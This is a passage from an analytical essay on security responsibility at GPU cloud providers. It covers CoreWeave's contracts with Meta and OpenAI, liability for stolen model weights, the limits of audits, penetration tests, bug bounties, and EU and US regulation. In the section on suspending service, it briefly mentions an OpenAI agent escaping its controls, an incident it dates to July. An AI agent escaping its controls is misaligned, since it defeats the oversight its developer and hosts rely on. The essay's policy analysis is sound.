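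For managed Kubernetes, NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the tenant responsible mainly for the applications in its containers. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* is similar, except that customers who rent virtual servers are also responsible for the operating system and firewall on those servers.

Lists like these leave responsibility unclear in some cases. A tenant who uses root access to alter a DPU is attacking the provider's equipment, but the provider sold them that access. If an intruder escapes a container through a driver flaw, the blame depends on who had agreed to update the driver. The contract has to assign responsibility in such cases, and most of these contracts are secret.

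### What CoreWeave promised Meta and OpenAI

Parts of two important contracts are public because CoreWeave filed them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Both are titled *Master Services Agreement*. The one with Meta dates from December 2023, and the one with OpenAI, which covers bare metal, dates from May 2025. Customers who simply open an account accept CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) instead.

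| | Standard terms | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standard | Service comes "as is" | Industry practice, plus a security exhibit | At least the care CoreWeave takes with its own data, industry standards, plus a security exhibit |
| When CoreWeave may look at the customer's data | To enforce its terms, investigate security problems or give support, among other reasons | To provide the service, investigate security risks or obey the law | Only to obey the law |
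| Notice of a breach | "Promptly and without undue delay" | Immediately, with a redacted deadline | Without undue delay, with a redaction where a deadline would stand |
| Subcontractors | No right of approval | Customer must approve them | Customer must approve those doing core work |
| Deletion after the customer leaves | Up to 180 days, after a recovery period of up to 30 | On request, with redacted periods | No retention, under rules in the security exhibit |

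In the published versions, CoreWeave redacted its deadlines for warning OpenAI of a security breach, the limits on its liability, the time each side has to fix a breach of contract and the names of the subcontractors that OpenAI approved. OpenAI's deadline for warning CoreWeave is visible, at 72 hours. The security exhibits, which presumably contain the technical requirements, appear only as titles. CoreWeave says that the missing terms aren't material and that it treats them as private.

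The visible terms of OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave are good. CoreWeave can't substitute hardware if this would weaken security, and its monitoring data must not reveal anything confidential about OpenAI's work. CoreWeave must report any unauthorised entry to a subcontractor's facility connected with OpenAI's information, whatever the cause. This probably covers a break-in at a landlord's data hall even if nothing is taken. OpenAI may also test CoreWeave's systems by trying to break into them. It must give CoreWeave the results and otherwise keep them confidential.

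If OpenAI wants stricter security than the contract requires, CoreWeave must treat the request like one for any other new feature. CoreWeave must agree unless the change is technically or commercially impracticable, and OpenAI pays the cost plus a margin. OpenAI could therefore get a measure such as RAND's separate room for SL4 on these terms.

The limits on CoreWeave's right to suspend service to OpenAI look unwise after the incidents of 2026. Under the Meta contract, CoreWeave can suspend the service at its own discretion to protect its network. Under the OpenAI contract, it can suspend only for unpaid bills, a legal order, an agreed outage, an event outside anyone's control, or at OpenAI's request. Even if OpenAI uses the machines unlawfully, CoreWeave can only claim compensation, not end the contract. OpenAI had good reason to want these limits, since a supplier that can switch off a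 training run has a lot of power over its customer. But if one of OpenAI's agents escaped its controls on a CoreWeave site and OpenAI was slow to notice, as it was in July, CoreWeave would have no clear contractual right to suspend the service, though it might do so anyway and argue about it afterwards.

### Who pays for stolen weights

Under its contract with CoreWeave, OpenAI is "solely responsible" for securing its own environment, unless CoreWeave or a subcontractor causes a breach by failing to meet the agreed security standards. If an attacker got in through an unknown flaw in a BMC that CoreWeave had properly maintained, OpenAI would probably bear the loss. CoreWeave's 2025 filing also includes a more generous clause from an unnamed customer's contract, under which CoreWeave covers third parties' claims over any security incident except to the extent that the customer caused it.

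Both promises concern claims by third parties, such as users whose data leaked. The main victim of a weight theft is the developer, whose largest loss would be future revenue. The OpenAI contract excludes damages for lost revenue in most cases, including a mere failure to meet the security standards. Neither this exclusion nor the cap on damages applies to gross negligence or a breach of confidentiality.

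Much could therefore depend on whether a theft by hackers counts as a breach of confidentiality by CoreWeave. Under the Meta contract, a failure under the security section is not a breach of confidentiality, so a cap applies. The public text of the OpenAI contract has no such sentence. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that CoreWeave had promised to guard the information carefully and hadn't done so, while CoreWeave's could point to the separate cap for security failures. It's hard to say who would win. Either way, payment would not get the weights back, and CoreWeave could pay only what it had.

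The Meta contract also bars CoreWeave from telling anyone else about a security incident without Meta's approval, unless the law requires it. Such clauses are normal, and they are one more reason a theft from a rented site might never become public.

Small customers get much less. The standard terms offer only credits for downtime, worth at most half the month's bill. CoreWeave's *Data Processing Agreement* contains extra promises about customer data but defines that data as personal data, so it offers little to a customer whose model is stolen. Hyperscalers' standard terms are modest too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content.

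### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 examine

Customers who can't negotiate usually ask for certificates. SOC 2 is an American standard under which an accounting firm reports on a company's controls. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the correct processing of data. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report is stronger evidence because the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three months and a year.

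ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages security. The company lists its risks, decides which controls it needs and shows an outside auditor that it follows its own system. The 2022 edition has a catalogue of 93 controls, including one on separating networks and one on managing configurations. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

A provider can pass its audits even if a missing InfiniBand key lets its tenants see each other. The auditor reads the policy on separating networks, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. If the provider changed its network settings 1,000 times in a year and made a mistake in ten of those changes, an auditor who checked 25 at random would have about a 22% chance of picking at least one bad change. The auditor would also have to recognise the mistake in a ticket, and there would be no ticket if nobody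 had set the key.

The audit can also miss a site. An audit report for 2025, for example, couldn't cover the data centres that CoreWeave opened in 2026. Nanos and colleagues don't report whether the providers with faulty keys held certificates, but nothing in either standard would have prevented them from holding one.

Certificates still have some value, because a company that has passed a serious SOC 2 audit probably removes former employees' accounts, keeps logs and has a plan for a breach. Some of the companies that lost keys in October 2026 had failed at measures this basic. CoreWeave aligns its programmes with both standards, and its landlords must do the same. According to CoreWeave's *Trust Center*, customers who sign a confidentiality agreement can ask to read its audit reports. They should first read the list of sites and services covered and the exceptions the auditor noted.

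### Tests that look for the flaw itself

| Method | What someone examines | Would it find a missing network key? | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | Policies, records, a sample of controls | Probably not | Customers, often under a confidentiality agreement |
| Penetration test | The systems that the provider lets testers attack | Yes, if the testers start as a tenant on that cluster | The provider, sometimes customers |
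| Bug bounty | Whatever outsiders choose within the rules | Perhaps, if the rules cover the cluster network | The provider, sometimes the public |
| Early-warning programme | Flaws in a vendor's products | No | Members, before everyone else |

In a penetration test, the provider hires people to try to break in. A competent tester with a tenant's login should quickly find a missing InfiniBand key. But many tests cover only the company's website and outer network, and customers rarely see the testers' instructions. CoreWeave advertises "advanced pentesting" without giving details.

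A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud with a paid programme, Together, which runs it through the bounty platform HackerOne. The other neoclouds offered at best a contact address. Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the worst flaws. All four large American cloud companies publish which systems researchers may test, and promise not to sue those who follow the rules. Without such a promise, a researcher who rents a server and probes its firmware may break the provider's terms. CoreWeave, for example, bans reverse engineering.

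Bounties also have problems. Nanos and colleagues report that AMD changed its rules after the fact to deny a researcher $10,000 for a flaw that allowed remote code execution, then imposed a 124-day silence instead of the usual 90 days. A neocloud would also run a risk by letting strangers attack machines that other customers are using. It could instead give them a small, separate cluster with fake tenants, which would cost little compared with one breach of its production machines.

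Early, confidential notice from Nvidia's programme helps with the patching delays found in the audits, but only if the provider can install fixes quickly. A provider that updates monthly would waste most of the advance notice.

AI may be making such secrecy less useful. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, argues that bugs found by AI are more or less public already, because other people with the same model will find them too. Security staff known to Nanos and colleagues agree. If they're right, an attacker may find the flaw during the quiet period. However, the vendor still needs time to write a fix, and members of the programme at least know to watch for attacks. I expect the programme to remain useful for firmware and drivers, whose source code outsiders often can't read.

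### Who should carry the burden

In November 2026, Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data and AI company Databricks, wrote on X that some "top" neoclouds "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms or physical datacenter security practices". According to Asianet Newsable, only one of those he had looked at separated customers well enough for him to consider putting Databricks' customers on it. He also complained about AI providers that promise not to keep customers' data and later add features that undermine the promise.

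Wendell's complaint deserves weight because his company buys computing on a large scale and has engineers who can judge the answers. It also fits the audit findings. But he doesn't name the neoclouds he examined or say how many there were, so nobody can check. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) treats Nebius as the apparent exception because Nebius had told shareholders that Databricks chose it after "a rigorous evaluation". That's a reasonable guess, but Nebius was describing research work, while Wendell was talking about customers' workloads.

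The providers have mostly responded with lists of controls. In Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?*, which appeared after Sutskever's warning and before Wendell's, CoreWeave points to identity checks, container security, encryption and network controls. Nebius points to new compliance controls and a partnership with the security company CrowdStrike. These lists are little evidence of security, since a provider with a misconfigured key could publish the same one. CoreWeave's engineering, such as its closed BMC channels and firmware checks, is better evidence. Nebius can fairly say that a demanding customer examined it and signed a contract.

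Others would leave most of the security work to the customer. On bare metal, a frontier developer already controls most of the software and can write its own standards into the contract. It also knows best what its weights are worth and who might want them. The OpenAI contract shows that this works to a considerable extent. But a developer can't inspect the firmware of every replacement server or choose the landlord's guards, so the neocloud still has to do those things well. The approach also doesn't help a start-up renting 64 GPUs.

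The GPU shortage weakens almost every buyer's bargaining position. Suresh Vasudevan, who runs the AI infrastructure company Clockwork.io, says in Computer Weekly's *Weighing up the enterprise risks of neocloud providers* that guaranteed capacity can outweigh other considerations when GPUs are short. He is talking about convenience, but buyers can also accept weaker security to get capacity. A right to cancel after a breach is also less useful when the buyer has no other cluster to move to. Large developers keep some leverage because their prepayments finance construction. However, OpenAI signed its contract in 2025, before the worst of the shortage, and might not get the same terms now.

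Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the contracted capacity arrives, according to Asianet Newsable's report on its prospectus. SpaceX also owns the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's. A customer paying that much can demand almost any security measure in its contract, but it still relies on a rival to carry those measures out.

Each company should be responsible for the layers it controls, which makes the neocloud responsible for firmware, BMCs and switches even when the customer has root access. OpenAI's contract comes fairly close to this, but the standard terms don't, and small customers can't change those terms without help from regulators.

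### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly what 10,000 H100s can do in a month. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

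A developer still has this duty when it rents computing capacity from a neocloud. If the neocloud leaves a security gap, the AI Office would pursue the developer, which would then have to rely on its contract with the neocloud. Developers therefore have a strong reason to insist on inspection rights.

The law doesn't define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives some detail. Signatories commit to protecting unreleased weights from insiders and from outside attackers other than states. They also agree to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning about them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Anthropic's own policy had excluded "sophisticated insiders" two months earlier, so the code as written is stricter on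 that point.

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers cloud and data-centre companies of medium size or larger, including neoclouds and many of their landlords. They must manage security risks, including those from their own suppliers. After a significant incident, they must warn the national authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours and submit a final report within about a month. National regulators can inspect large providers before anything has gone wrong. The maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide revenue.

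EU countries had to turn NIS2 into national law by October 2024, but many missed the deadline, including the Netherlands, where Nebius has its headquarters. Once in force, these laws come closest to giving a regulator the right to ask a neocloud about its network keys. NIS2 doesn't cover a frontier developer just for training models, but it could cover one that also sells cloud services.

### The United States

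| Law or proposal | Binds | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Since January 2026 | State emergency office receives reports, attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | From January 2027 | New office in the state's financial regulator, attorney general can sue |
| Federal customer-identification rule | Compute provider | Proposed in January 2024 | Commerce Department |
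| Defence Department security framework | Contractors, possibly of both kinds | Once it enters contracts | Defence Department |

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft or tampering, and to follow what they publish. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer that promised little could comply easily. It also requires no outside audit, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

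SB 53's reporting duty is also narrow. Under its provision on weight theft, a theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If a government copied a model from a rented cluster and nobody was hurt, the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to tell California. When a report is required, the developer normally has 15 days to submit it.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law binds a company merely because it rents out GPUs. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut those customers down. The shutdown requirement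 would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later contract.

The federal identification rule would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of their large training runs. It is aimed at misuse of American computing power, but it would also help protect other tenants, because someone who wanted to rent a server, alter its firmware and return it would have to identify themselves or fake an identity.

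Under SEC rules, a listed American company that decides a cyber incident is material has four business days to tell its investors. The rules apply to CoreWeave and to any listed developer.

The proposals for secure data centres rely mainly on government purchasing. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and the defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Defence Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys. A neocloud with enough private customers can ignore those requirements, but one that wants military work may have to meet them, and could then offer the same data halls to frontier developers.
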